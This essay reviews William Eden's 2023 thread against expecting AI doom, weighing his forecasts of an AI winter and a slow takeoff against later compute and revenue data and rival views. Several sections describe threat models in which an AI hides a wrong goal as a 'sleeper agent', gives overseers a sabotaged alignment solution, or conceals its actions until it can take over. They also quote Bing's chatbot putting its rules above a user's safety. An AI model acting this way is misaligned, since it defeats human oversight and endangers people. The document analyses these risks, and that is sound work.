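# William Eden's 2023 case against expecting AI doom

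## Who William Eden is and what his thread claimed

"AI doom" commonly refers to advanced artificial intelligence killing humanity or permanently taking control from it. On 28 February 2023, William Eden, a long-time reader of the blogs where much of the debate about it began, posted a 66-message thread on Twitter (now X) explaining why he was "personally not worried yet". He expected the AI boom to end in a slump, and he expected any transition to far more powerful systems to be gradual. He also suspected that social pressure was pushing people towards alarm, and he told most of his readers not to panic.

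Eden wrote as something of an insider. By his own account, he found *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about reasoning and its failures, around 2007, and he knew many of the people he disagreed with. The blog's main writers then were the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist whose essays there gave rise to the "rationalist" community. In his 2026 post *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke dates the worry among AI researchers to the mid-2000s and treats Yudkowsky as its founding figure. Eden therefore met the argument close to its source and had about sixteen years to be persuaded by it. That doesn't make him right, but critics can't dismiss him as someone who had never heard the case.

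### The argument he was answering

The case for doom is that AGI will arrive soon, improve too fast for anyone to correct it, and have aims that differ from ours.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. In early 2023, the main reason for expecting it soon was the large language model (LLM), an AI trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on LLMs. Developers had been improving LLMs largely by using more compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). If more compute kept making LLMs more capable, developers could perhaps reach AGI without a great discovery.

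The step about speed depends on how engineers normally make things safe. They build them, watch them fail and fix the fault. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI under his first name and is much more worried than Eden, explained why this might not work (Zvi, in *AI #2*, published within days of the thread). Developers work out their safety methods on weak systems, and he expects most of those methods to fail on strong ones. He adds that developers may not notice which release is the first dangerous one. They get only one chance with that release, because a system able to take control would leave nobody able to try again.

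A hard takeoff, also called a fast takeoff, would make this worse. In a hard takeoff, AI goes from useful to far beyond humans in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to correct mistakes. A slow takeoff is gradual enough to leave time to react. Those who expect a hard takeoff point out that an AGI would be software. In May 2023 Zvi reproduced a definition of superintelligence by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an AI safety researcher, that compares AI with people. A person takes about twenty years to become competent, but once one capable AI exists, its owners can copy it immediately and edit it in ways that nobody can edit a brain.

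Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. Pessimists expect such a system to do harm because they think nobody knows how to align one smarter than its makers. One standard method trains a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. Zvi argues that with a sufficiently intelligent system, this method will reward whatever fools the raters. He adds that people cannot state what they want well enough for it to be safe to carry out literally.

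Yudkowsky gave his own version in a reply to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who had joked that dogs "have mostly solved the human alignment problem" but that he did not want to be a dog. In the reply, which Zvi printed in full, Yudkowsky said that people keep dogs because they cannot build anything that does a dog's job better. Even so, people bred dogs from wolves, and they neuter them because unneutered dogs are inconvenient. He argued that a superintelligence would not be limited in this way. Even without hating people, a superintelligence that wanted something humans happen to provide could arrange matter to provide the same thing better and with fewer resources.

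This is a good reply to the analogy, but it assumes an AI powerful enough to design living things better than natural selection does. With a weaker AI, an arrangement like the one between dogs and humans might last for a while. The last step of the argument therefore depends on the other two.

Yudkowsky put the conclusion to a general audience in *Time* magazine a month after Eden's thread. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* quotes him as saying that if anyone builds an AI far smarter than people in conditions at all like those of 2023, the most likely outcome is the death of "literally everyone on Earth". Nate Soares, who later wrote a book with Yudkowsky, has since told the podcast Clearer Thinking that building such an AI soon, with anything like modern methods and understanding, "would be a death sentence". Both statements are conditional on present methods. Somebody who thinks AGI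 is decades away can accept them and still not be worried yet, since the methods may be quite different by then, and this leaves room for Eden's argument.

### The mood of February 2023

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. About two and a half months later, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, and users soon learned that the chatbot's internal name was Sydney. Zvi collected examples of its output in *AI #1*. It told a user who had published its hidden instructions, "My rules are more important than not harming you". Someone who asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing ended up arguing with it about whether the year was 2022. In a long conversation with a *New York Times* reporter, it declared its love and insisted that the reporter was unhappily married. It compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler. Microsoft responded by limiting users to five messages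 per conversation and fifty per day.

None of this showed that the system wanted anything. Zvi warned against taking such output too seriously, since an LLM asked about its dark side will predict the sort of text that usually follows such a question. He was more disturbed that Microsoft had released a product in this state, apparently to get ahead of Google. He wrote that people "who had not previously freaked out are now freaking out".

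OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also published a statement in the last week of February saying that it would operate as if the risks of AGI were existential but would keep building towards it. Zvi reported a Monmouth University poll in which only 9% of Americans thought AI would do more good than harm, down from 20% in 1987. Yudkowsky had just set out his views in a podcast interview that was circulating among rationalists. A reader of the rationalist blogs who felt calm at the end of that month was somewhat out of step, and Eden's thread is best read as an explanation to friends.

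### The four claims and their limits

Eden opened by claiming that another AI winter was coming, meaning a period when interest in AI and funding for it collapse after the technology falls short of expectations. He thought that AI systems were too unreliable to earn what investors expected, and that the world's compute would probably not grow by more than another factor of 100. AI had already been through two winters, so the outside view, which judges a case by how similar cases turned out rather than by its own details, gives a forecast of another winter some initial support.

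He then argued that a slow takeoff was far more likely than a hard one, so people would see trouble coming and have time to respond. Third, he suspected that social pressure distorts what people believe and say in communities where many predict doom. He therefore advised most readers not to panic or rearrange their lives around the prospect of doom.

Eden's forecast of an AI winter is an argument against the idea that AGI will arrive soon, and with his takeoff claim Eden disputes that it will improve too fast to correct. His point about social pressure is a reason to give less weight to the number of intelligent people who accept the argument for doom, but it doesn't refute any step of that argument. None of his four claims is that a superhuman AI would share human aims.

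Eden's claims came with important caveats. He gave no probability of doom, did not rule out a hard takeoff, and called the eventual arrival of very strong agents (AI systems that pursue goals on their own) "a near certainty". He expected "several decades" to pass before the future is out of human hands, which leaves open whether the end of human control would be a catastrophe. He also said he was offering a quick thread rather than a sourced essay, so it would be unfair to fault it for missing citations, but readers cannot check much of it against evidence he supplied.

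Eden's four claims do not deny that AI could be dangerous, though many people at the time did. Zvi was collecting examples in the same weeks. One of his followers put the probability of danger at exactly zero. Others held that LLMs only parrot their training text and so could not be a step towards real intelligence. The economist Garett Jones argued that very high intelligence brings only modest returns, which would make a superhuman AI less formidable than it sounds. Eden's claims do not depend on any of these positions.

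Zvi also offered a test for telling a serious sceptic from a dismissive one. He thought that reasonable positions covered most of the range from certain doom to near-certain success, and that almost every well-considered sceptical view still left the problem too important to ignore. If an oracle told him that the chance of ruin from building AGI was 10%, he would be delighted by the odds but still treat the matter as urgent. He distinguished this from "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny probability of an enormous loss is used to outweigh every other consideration, because 10% is not a tiny probability.

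It is hard to say whether Eden passes this test because he named no figure. His near certainty about strong agents suggests that he did not treat the problem as a fantasy. But "not worried yet" is about when to worry, and a person could say it while putting the chance of eventual doom at 5% or at 50%. The thread is strongest as a case about timing. If progress turned out both faster and more abrupt than he expected, the four claims would give little other reason not to expect doom.

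### How the thread spread, and the range of opinion around it

In early March, Zvi summarised Eden's thread, which he called a "mega-tweetstorm". He put it under market news rather than in his section on doom, and remarked that AI could deserve a great deal of investment and still attract too much. A week later, in *AI #3*, he pointed out that OpenAI had just cut the price of using ChatGPT in other software by 90%, which fit poorly with what Eden had said about costs. At the end of the month, Erich Grunewald published a full-length answer to the winter forecast, *The Prospect of an AI Winter*. Grunewald, an AI governance researcher, admitted that a winter would more or less put him out of work. He thought one unlikely, but wrote that he would be relieved to be wrong because humanity seemed completely unprepared.

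The most prominent link came from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog is among the most widely read in the rationalist community. In a March 2023 post on why he was less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, Astral Codex Ten (2023), he linked to "related cases" by Eden and by Katja Grace, a researcher known for her surveys of machine learning experts. He was acknowledging Eden as someone worth reading on the less alarmed side, but he did not discuss the thread's arguments. He also listed the estimates of the probability of doom then current among people who took the risk seriously.

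| Source of the estimate | Probability of doom |
|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | 2% |
| Will MacAskill, philosopher | 3% |
| Median machine learning researcher in Grace's survey | 5–10% |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 10–20% |
| Average person working on alignment | about 30% |
| Scott Alexander himself | about 33% |
| Eli Lifland, competitive forecaster | 35% |
| Holden Karnofsky, then on leave from running the funder Open Philanthropy | 50% |
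| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 90% |

The figures are rough. Alexander noted that Karnofsky's was for only "a somewhat related question", and that other people besides Yudkowsky were above 50% but were either less well known or had not published a number. Aaronson had recently used the same 2% for a different quantity, his "Faust parameter", meaning the risk he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Zvi complained that Aaronson had given no argument for the danger being that low. People who had read the same essays and often knew one another still differed by a factor of more than forty, and even the lowest estimate was one in fifty, a risk that would be intolerable in almost any other technology. Eden could have held any of the lower figures, and perhaps some of the middle ones, without contradicting his thread.

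Later estimates have mostly fallen in the middle of the same range. Newell Street's *On AI Doom* lists 20% from Elon Musk and 50% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. It also lists 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for a "really, really bad outcome", which need not mean extinction. Aaronson's views have changed more on policy than on how a takeover would happen. In his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he still suspected that practical bottlenecks would get in the way of a takeover in hours or days, a doubt close to Eden's about hard takeoff, but he came away convinced that governments need to be more cautious.

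Eden made at least one later remark on AI. In May 2023 he replied "roll to disbelieve", a phrase from role-playing games, to a claim that an AI reading news headlines could earn 500% on the stock market. *AI #11* repeated the phrase with approval. The remark does not address takeoff, alignment or extinction, so this account of his position rests on his February 2023 thread.

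## Would there be another AI winter?

Funders have lost patience with AI twice. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a person can do. Progress fell far short of that, and the first winter, from about 1974 to 1980, followed a hostile British review called the Lighthill report. The second, from about 1987 to 1993, followed disappointment with "expert systems", programs that applied hand-written rules and failed easily on cases the rules didn't cover. In *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, Grunewald blames both winters mainly on results that fell short of the promises. He and Eden disagree about whether the systems of 2023 were good enough to avoid a third.

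Eden's forecast has five parts:

1. Chips are improving more slowly than they used to, and their supply is fragile.
2. The world's total AI compute will probably grow by no more than two further orders of magnitude (a factor of 100), which he doubts is enough for AGI.
3. A chatbot query costs three to five times as much as a web search.
4. Work that can tolerate 99% accuracy holds little of the economy's value.
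5. Investors will therefore be disappointed and pull back within "a few years".

The limit on compute is a reason to doubt that AGI is near, but it would not cause a winter by itself. Grunewald guessed that most investors in 2023 wanted a return within ten years from ordinary products. If those products made money, investment could continue even if AGI never arrived. Eden's case for a winter therefore depends mostly on his claims about cost and reliability.

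### Chips and their suppliers

Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Eden thought it was "looking weaker and weaker" and that the price of computation had stopped falling exponentially. Grunewald, who admits he is no chip expert, replied that chips have got past earlier limits by improving in other ways. Around 2005, shrinking transistors stopped making single processor cores much faster, so manufacturers put more cores on each chip. Grunewald expected vertical stacking, better packaging and new transistor designs to help next.

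So far Grunewald has been right about this. Since 2023 the computing performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year, according to *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that Nvidia's leading chip of 2022 cost six times as much as its leading chip of 2016 but did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Some of the improvement came from reducing the precision of the numbers in a calculation, which engineers cannot keep doing for much longer. Each halving roughly doubles a chip's speed, and designers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4.

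Eden's argument about supply was stronger. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Three companies make most of the specialised memory the chips need. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers took over 90% of that memory and of the most advanced chip packaging in 2025. They therefore can't get much more by outbidding other customers. Eden gave the example of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan disrupting supply. TSMC is building plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but such a war could still cause an AI winter, even if AI were very profitable.

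### How much compute the world can add

Eden's factor of 100 applied to the world's total AI compute, not to the compute used to train a single model, which has been growing faster.

Epoch AI measures the world total in "H100-equivalents", which it calculates by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024 (*AI Chip Sales*). Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The total tripled that year, and the compute added was 2.7 times what was added in 2024. The earlier totals follow from these figures. For 2026, the last row of the table assumes growth of 2.6 times, the most recent yearly rate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

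| End of year | Total AI compute sold (millions of H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 2023 | about 1.7 |
| 2024 | about 6.7 |
| 2025 | about 20 |
| 2026 (projected) | about 52 |

That is about a 30-fold increase in three years. Growth since Eden's thread must be greater, because most of the 2023 surge came after he wrote, but an exact factor is hard to give because the count leaves out many older chips. Even measured from the end of 2023, the increase would pass a hundredfold in early 2028 at the same growth rate. Eden's ceiling looks too low, although growth has not clearly exceeded it yet.

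Training runs have grown faster still, with compute for leading language models rising fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, which trained Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, roughly 500 times the largest runs in the data Grunewald used in 2023. Training runs can grow faster than the world's total computing power because developers can use a larger share of the world's chips and train for longer. Epoch AI found that most of the growth since 2010 came from higher spending, and less from better hardware.

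This growth cannot continue indefinitely. The five AI developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's AI compute between them at the end of 2025. If two of them together held 20% and their share grew by a third each year, they would hold about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. After that, their growth would depend on how fast the world can make chips. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would then require spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. Eden was right that there is a limit, but he expected it too early.

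Whether another factor of 100 is enough for AGI is harder to check. Grunewald wrote about "transformative AI", roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and thought that 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP would probably be enough using the methods of 2022. That was about eleven orders of magnitude beyond the largest models of the time, so on this point he was asking for far more compute than Eden thought the world would have. He made up the difference in three ways:

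- Chips would keep getting cheaper, with performance per dollar doubling every 1.5 to 3.1 years until 2030 and half as fast afterwards.
- Spending on a training run would double every six to ten months until it reached $10 billion.
- Better algorithms would keep reducing the compute needed for a given result.

His model gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040 and 80% by 2045. When he replaced 10<sup>35</sup> with a range of 10<sup>28</sup> to 10<sup>33</sup>, taken from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, the median moved to 2029. Changing one uncertain input shifted the result by eleven years, which is a good reason not to rely on the model much. A commenter also objected that researchers had properly measured how fast algorithms improve only for image recognition, and even those estimates of how long compute needs take to halve ranged from 4 to 25 months.

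Other readers argued about whether progress had already slowed. One, sympathetic to Eden, observed that GPT-4 came nearly three years after GPT-3, while GPT-3 came about a year after GPT-2. Another thought scale was irrelevant because the important defects were things like poor memory, which engineers could fix in years or months.

Later progress fits the second reader's view better. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability have gained 6 points a year. Eden had qualified his claim, though, writing that scaling looked played out "without some major changes (new architecture/paradigm?)". Reasoning models arguably count as such a change. If so, his doubts about scaling the methods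 of 2023 could be partly right, even though the progress he doubted arrived.

### The cost of an answer

Eden's cost argument was about web search, where margins are thin. Podcast hosts had estimated that a ChatGPT query cost ten times as much as a Google search, and analysts he had spoken to said three to five times. He considered a cost gap that large hopeless in a business where he thought a 10% improvement was a big advantage.

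Grunewald answered that the performance per dollar of AI chips was doubling about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a threefold gap would close in 3.3 years (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 doublings) and a fivefold gap in 4.9 years (log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 doublings). He rounded this to between three and six years. He assumed that the chatbot would stay the same, that nobody would find more efficient ways to run it, and that ordinary searches would not get much cheaper.

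Chips have improved slightly faster than that, doubling in performance per dollar every 1.7 years since 2023. At this rate the gap closes 2.7 to 3.9 years after February 2023, between late 2025 and early 2027. Better use of the chips has also helped. In the year to November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power did about 1.8 times as much of this work.

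This does not mean that AI companies' bills are falling. Newer models often do much more computation for each request, and developers want more chips than they can get. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, March 2026) reported rising rental prices even for chips almost two generations old. But prices are rising because customers want more AI than suppliers can provide, whereas Eden expected that too few customers would find it worth the cost.

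Search was also a poor guide to how AI would make money. Grunewald cited an estimate that ChatGPT's hardware cost $700,000 a day. Spread over 13 million users, that is about $1.60 per person a month, and OpenAI was already selling subscriptions for $20 a month. Most users paid nothing, so these figures don't show that ChatGPT made a profit, but a company that can charge its users directly doesn't have to keep its costs as low as those of a search engine funded by advertising.

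### Whether 99% is good enough

Eden said the parts of the economy that can use answers that are 99% correct are "ones that don't create/capture most of the value".

Small error rates matter because they compound. Suppose a task has 100 steps that must all go right, and errors are independent. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of completing the task is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. If each succeeds 99.9% of the time, the chance is about 90%. Eden argued that each additional nine of reliability is far harder to reach than the one before.

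The calculation assumes, however, that any error ruins the whole task. If a programmer or an automatic test catches and corrects nine errors out of ten, the effective success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the same model completes the long task 90% of the time. Success then depends on how easily somebody can spot a mistake. Errors in a program often show up when a programmer runs it, but a wrong medical diagnosis may go unnoticed for months.

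Grunewald replied that people judge AI by its newest abilities, which are always its least reliable, and stop paying attention once an ability becomes dependable. His example was sorting lists of single-digit numbers. Two years earlier, another experimenter had given 32 worked examples to GPT-3, which then sorted lists of five numbers correctly in 10 of 50 attempts and lists of ten in none. A prompt that looked like computer code raised the scores to 38 and 2. Grunewald gave ChatGPT five lists of ten, and it sorted them all correctly. When he asked it to sort five such lists at once, it got four right. This is a tiny test of a task that ordinary software does perfectly, so it is evidence of improvement but not much evidence of economic value.

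One commenter made a better case for unreliable AI, arguing that a system that proposed 100 scientific ideas, 90 of them worth testing, would be more useful than almost any scientist. Another replied that nobody would use a calculator that was wrong 10% of the time. Both are right about their own examples. Grunewald concluded that what mattered was whether a failure could cause serious harm.

Since then, AI has spread fastest in work that people can check. Anthropic added $6 billion to its annualised revenue in February 2026, which Chiam and colleagues attribute to broad adoption of its coding tool. In mathematics, where a reader can in principle verify every step, Epoch AI found acknowledgements of AI use in 25% of new preprints in August 2026, up from 4% in April. Software is a valuable industry, so Eden's claim that work that tolerates errors holds little of the economy's value looks wrong,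 at least where checking is easy.

Self-driving cars were his best example, because a serious mistake can kill someone before anybody corrects it. He contrasted steering between cones in a desert with "navigating a busy city street". Grunewald accepted that driving combines many subtasks, that the rarest are the hardest, and that this made a winter slightly more likely. But he noted that investors had not abandoned the industry, which raised over $12 billion in 2021 despite years of missed deadlines.

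Self-driving cars succeeded on city streets. Waymo, a sister company of Google, now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, and its own analyses have found far fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. It has recalled its software more than once, first in 2024, after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck while a tow truck was pulling it at an odd angle. Eden was right that unusual situations would be the hard part, but a company can run a large service while still working on them.

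### Spending and returns

Investors have not pulled back. Nvidia's data-centre revenue is a fair measure of what the world spends on AI chips. According to figures Epoch AI collected, it rose from $15.0 billion in the fiscal year that ended just before Eden's thread to $115.3 billion two years later. By May 2026, total capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output.

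Revenue has also grown very quickly. Grunewald reported that OpenAI expected $1 billion in 2024, and a commenter on a later crash forecast put the actual figure at $3.7 billion, with a loss of about $5 billion. Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. Its spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

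The strongest remaining part of Eden's case is the worry that AI will not earn enough to justify spending on this scale. Capital spending already takes up most of the operating profits of the big cloud companies, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that it will keep growing rapidly after 2026. But a pause in that growth would fall well short of a winter, because the stock of chips could keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat. An August 2026 study of Anthropic in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* also found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

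### The odds of a crash

Grunewald put the chance of an AI winter by 2030 at 5%, defining a winter as a drop of at least 50% in annual global AI investment. He thought the most likely causes were an end to the gains from scaling, a shortage of good training data, or models that kept failing on problems unlike those they had been trained on.

Several commenters thought Grunewald's definition was too easy to meet. One guessed that the dot-com crash would have qualified, even though internet use kept growing afterward. That commenter put the chance of a similar fall in AI investment above 30%, but expected an "AI autumn" instead of a winter, in which money and users remain but advances become rarer. Another put the chance of a large fall well above 30%, since investment rises and falls with the economy. Grunewald replied that he had made the definition lenient to be charitable to Eden, and that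 if even a fall of that size was unlikely, a true winter was even less likely.

But this only works if 5% is a sensible figure for the lenient definition, and it looks too low. Grunewald himself noted that corporate investment in AI fell by 49% from 2014 to 2015, just short of his threshold, and few people remember 2015 as an AI winter. Private investment in cryptocurrency companies fell by 48% from 2018 to 2019. Investment this volatile can halve without much being wrong with the technology. His 5% may be reasonable for the longer collapse that Eden had in mind.

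Forecasts of a crash have changed just as much. The commenter who reported OpenAI's loss first put the chance of a large fall in AI investment and a stock market crash within five years at 80% or more. The estimate rose above 90%, fell to 40% as technology executives gained influence over the US government, then rose to 70% for the period to August 2029. The reasons for the later rise included OpenAI's losses, Microsoft's cancelled data-centre deals and cheap competition from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

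The same commenter does not find a crash reassuring. This person thinks that within twenty years, technology companies could build robots that navigate many environments on their own and automate much of the world's physical work, which would put society on a path to the extinction of all current life. This view is consistent with expecting a crash. British railway shares lost about 60% of their value between 1845 and 1850, but the country kept its railways. After an AI crash, the data centres and published research would still exist, and companies could buy chips cheaply from bankrupt rivals.

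A winter would therefore delay the danger without removing it. That is enough for someone who is only "not worried yet", and more time would be valuable if researchers used it to work out how to align powerful systems. But in a winter, those researchers could lose their funding too.

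## Would progress be slow enough to learn from mistakes?

Even if no AI winter comes, Eden expects people to have time to react. He thinks the real world is so complex that an agent lacking one necessary ability will fail, however good it is at everything else. For example, an AI that could plan a takeover but couldn't tell when people had become suspicious would probably give itself away. He also observed that no system of 2023 had "closed the loop" on improving itself. In a closed loop, an AI would build a better AI, which would build a better one still, without waiting for people.

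Without such a loop, developers make progress by trial and error. Eden expects the early mistakes to be damaging but survivable, and expects people to learn from them. On alignment, he claims only that researchers can practise on working systems that fall short of AGI, including LLMs.

Eden expected a slow takeoff, but he guessed that getting from AGI to "absolute superhuman dominance" would still take only months to years, and governments often need longer than that to pass a law. Since he also expected several decades to pass before humans lost control of the future, most of the learning would have to happen before AGI arrived. His takeoff argument therefore depends on his forecast of an AI winter, because if AGI comes early, people lose much of the time in which he expected them to learn.

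Eden conceded that people had learned little from COVID, so even a serious mistake may not teach them anything. He also conceded that someone might find a much better algorithm without warning, and that an influx of talent made this more likely. The second concession matters more now because the AI boom has kept attracting talented people.

The blogger Sarah Constantin had made a case similar to Eden's in her April 2023 post "Why I Am Not An AI Doomer", but she withdrew it in *Rethinking AI*. The post had rested on doubts that machine learning would ever produce whatever makes human intelligence special. She had assumed that nobody would fund researchers who departed from the prevailing methods, and that robots trained with AI made no business sense. Then investors put $675 million into one such robot company, Figure AI. She concluded that if there is enough money in building the most powerful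 technology, somebody will eventually overcome the obstacles. She still felt unworried, but no longer had a settled view of what would happen after AGI.

### The physical world as a brake

Constantin still holds one part of her old position, and it supports Eden. She thinks an AI can master the physical world only by interacting with it, because papers and manuals leave out too much of what an inventor needs to know. She is willing to bet that no drug will enter clinical trials without a laboratory experiment first. If she is right, even a very intelligent AI would have to run experiments, which take time and which people might notice.

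Scott Alexander's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), the post that linked to Eden's thread, considers a related obstacle. An AI that killed everyone with existing kinds of weapons would soon lose its electricity, since nobody would be left to run the power stations. To avoid this, it would first need control of a largely automated economy or molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines about the size of large molecules that could copy themselves and build things. Scientists disagree about whether such machines are possible. Alexander thought if they were easy to make, the gap between AIs able to solve alignment and AIs able to kill everyone would be very short.

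But people can supply the abilities an AI lacks. Alexander also describes AIs that behave well while companies and governments hand them more and more economic, industrial and military work. In that case, the world's complexity would slow a takeover without making anyone notice it.

Yudkowsky disputed Eden's premise more directly, in an online exchange with Christiano two years before Eden wrote. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about a precise version of slow takeoff, in which the world's output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, which would be obvious. Yudkowsky expected no such period because he thought regulation and caution would keep most AI out of the economy while laboratory prototypes advanced quickly. Output would therefore stay near its trend until the world ended.

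His main evidence was that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" that humans have but far less than 10% of the human effect on the environment. Natural selection favoured ancestors who could chip handaxes and outwit one another, and the same brains could later build nuclear power stations. A small change in design apparently supplied many missing abilities at once. If that can happen in AI, Eden cannot count on dangerous abilities arriving one at a time.

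The example shows that such jumps are possible, but it is weaker evidence about how likely they are in AI. Evolution did not select animals for having a large effect on the world, whereas AI companies are trying to make every version of their products more useful. Yudkowsky dismissed this reply as an argument from ignorance, though he granted that systems like GPT-3 were following the gradual path somewhat more than evolution had. Since then, LLMs have improved quickly but without a leap like the one from chimpanzees to humans. This is closer to what Eden expected.

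### AI that improves AI

Eden's observation about human involvement has held up less well. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research. People still take part, but they do less of the work than in 2023.

Nobody knows how much this will speed things up. In *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, Alexander defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks 2027 is possible mainly because AI might speed up its own improvement. If AGI does arrive by then, researchers will have had only about four years of practice since Eden's thread.

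Eden calls self-improvement one of the biggest unknowns in his forecast. Progress depends on both talent and compute, and no one has seen what happens when there is far more talent than compute. Millions of AI researchers might achieve little because they lack chips for their experiments, or progress might "go vertical". He also estimates how long after AGI several later steps would happen.

| Step after AGI | 25% chance it takes less than | 50% chance it takes less than | 75% chance it takes less than |
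|---|---|---|---|
| AI clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI that could advance technology by a century in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| People could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

These are guesses, and Alexander admits that he got the last row by a "hand-wavey" combination of other estimates. But someone can agree with Eden about speed and still be quite worried. Alexander's median of ten years until people lose the ability to stop AI is, if anything, slower than Eden's months to years, though they were not describing exactly the same endpoint. He still gives a 20% chance that the first AIs past that point will want to eliminate humanity. Christiano, who defended slow takeoff against Yudkowsky, put the chance of doom at 10–20% in early 2023.

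### Help from weaker AIs

Alexander argued in 2023 that progress could be slow enough to learn from mistakes. He supposed an AI with a single inhuman goal and enough intelligence to invent a weapon that kills everyone. Since it would have to do this alone and in secret, it would need to be smarter than Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. AIs as intelligent as those two, but not capable of killing everyone, should arrive first. People could have millions of them work on alignment, give them plenty of compute and run whatever experiments they asked for. People might also learn from each generation's failures how to fix the next, or become frightened enough to slow down.

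Eden hoped researchers could practise on working systems, and Alexander added that those systems could do some of the research. Alexander thought helpful AIs would probably come in time, but he still put the chance of doom at about 33% because some of them might be "sleeper agents".

He imagined developers training an AI to make cake, but the AI comes to want a particular arrangement of sugar and fat molecules. Cake satisfies that want 94%, and some strange crystal satisfies it 99.9%. If the AI is intelligent enough, it knows that people would retrain it as soon as it started making crystals, so it makes excellent cake and waits. When people ask it to solve alignment, it gives them a convincing solution that doesn't work. Trial and error would catch only the AIs that were too stupid to hide their faults.

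This is a serious problem for Eden, because people can only learn from mistakes they can see. How serious it is depends partly on whether people can check an AI's work. Alexander pointed out that many students who could never have invented calculus can confirm that it gives correct answers. A friend of his replied that students can also use Newton's theory of gravity, but it took Einstein to notice that the theory was slightly wrong.

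The answer also depends on when AIs become coherent, meaning they consistently pursue one goal instead of following a loose collection of habits. If that happens around the level of a person with an IQ of 150, Alexander expects everyone to die. If it happens at something like an IQ of 1,000, he expects people to muddle through with help from the less coherent AIs that came before.

By 2026 Eden had thought of another difficulty for the sleeper agents. An AI with the wrong goal would try to give its successor the same goal, so it would need to solve alignment for itself while giving people false results. That is harder than doing bad research, and he thought people might catch the AI by testing for lies or setting AIs against one another.

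### The first attempt that counts

Yudkowsky objects that lessons learned by trial and error on weak systems may fail the first time they really matter. Gradual progress would not necessarily prevent this. An hour before physicists started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, their pile of uranium and graphite was almost ready to sustain one, and it did nothing dramatic.

He applied the same reasoning to deception. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators will come before one that can hide everything, perhaps by only two hours. The earlier AI will do nothing suspicious, because it will expect its operators to catch it. A still weaker one may learn to avoid whatever its operators object to, and they will probably think they have trained it well. The operators therefore get no useful warning, even though each AI is only slightly more capable than the last.

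The same dispute came up in the week of Eden's thread, when OpenAI said that it would release weaker systems and learn from them, to avoid having only one chance to get things right. Zvi objected that the releases would speed up the race between companies. He also already doubted that such lessons would carry over. For example, he was confident that one excellent engineer could cut an LLM's rate of made-up answers from 20% to 2%, but he expected the same techniques to be useless against a dangerous AI.

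Zvi did not direct any of this at Eden, and his reply to the thread concerned only cost. The newsletter with that reply also contains some support for Eden's view on learning from mistakes. Yudkowsky asked Microsoft to stop its Bing chatbot from claiming to be conscious, and the company changed it about three hours later. Zvi was "unironically giddy", less about the change itself than about Microsoft's ability to notice such a problem and respond quickly.

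A company that has practised responding to faults may keep that ability even when its earlier fixes stop working. But it has to notice a fault before it can respond, and Yudkowsky's argument is about faults that an AI conceals.

### Are LLMs a reason for optimism?

Some people go further than Eden and argue that LLMs show alignment to be easier than pessimists feared. LLMs learn from a huge amount of human writing, including much of what people have written about right and wrong, so developers do not have to specify human values from scratch. Alexander describes LLMs as "surprisingly friendly and non-plotting". He adds that training a model towards or away from good behaviour in one area often affects its behaviour in others, as if it had learned good and evil as general concepts.

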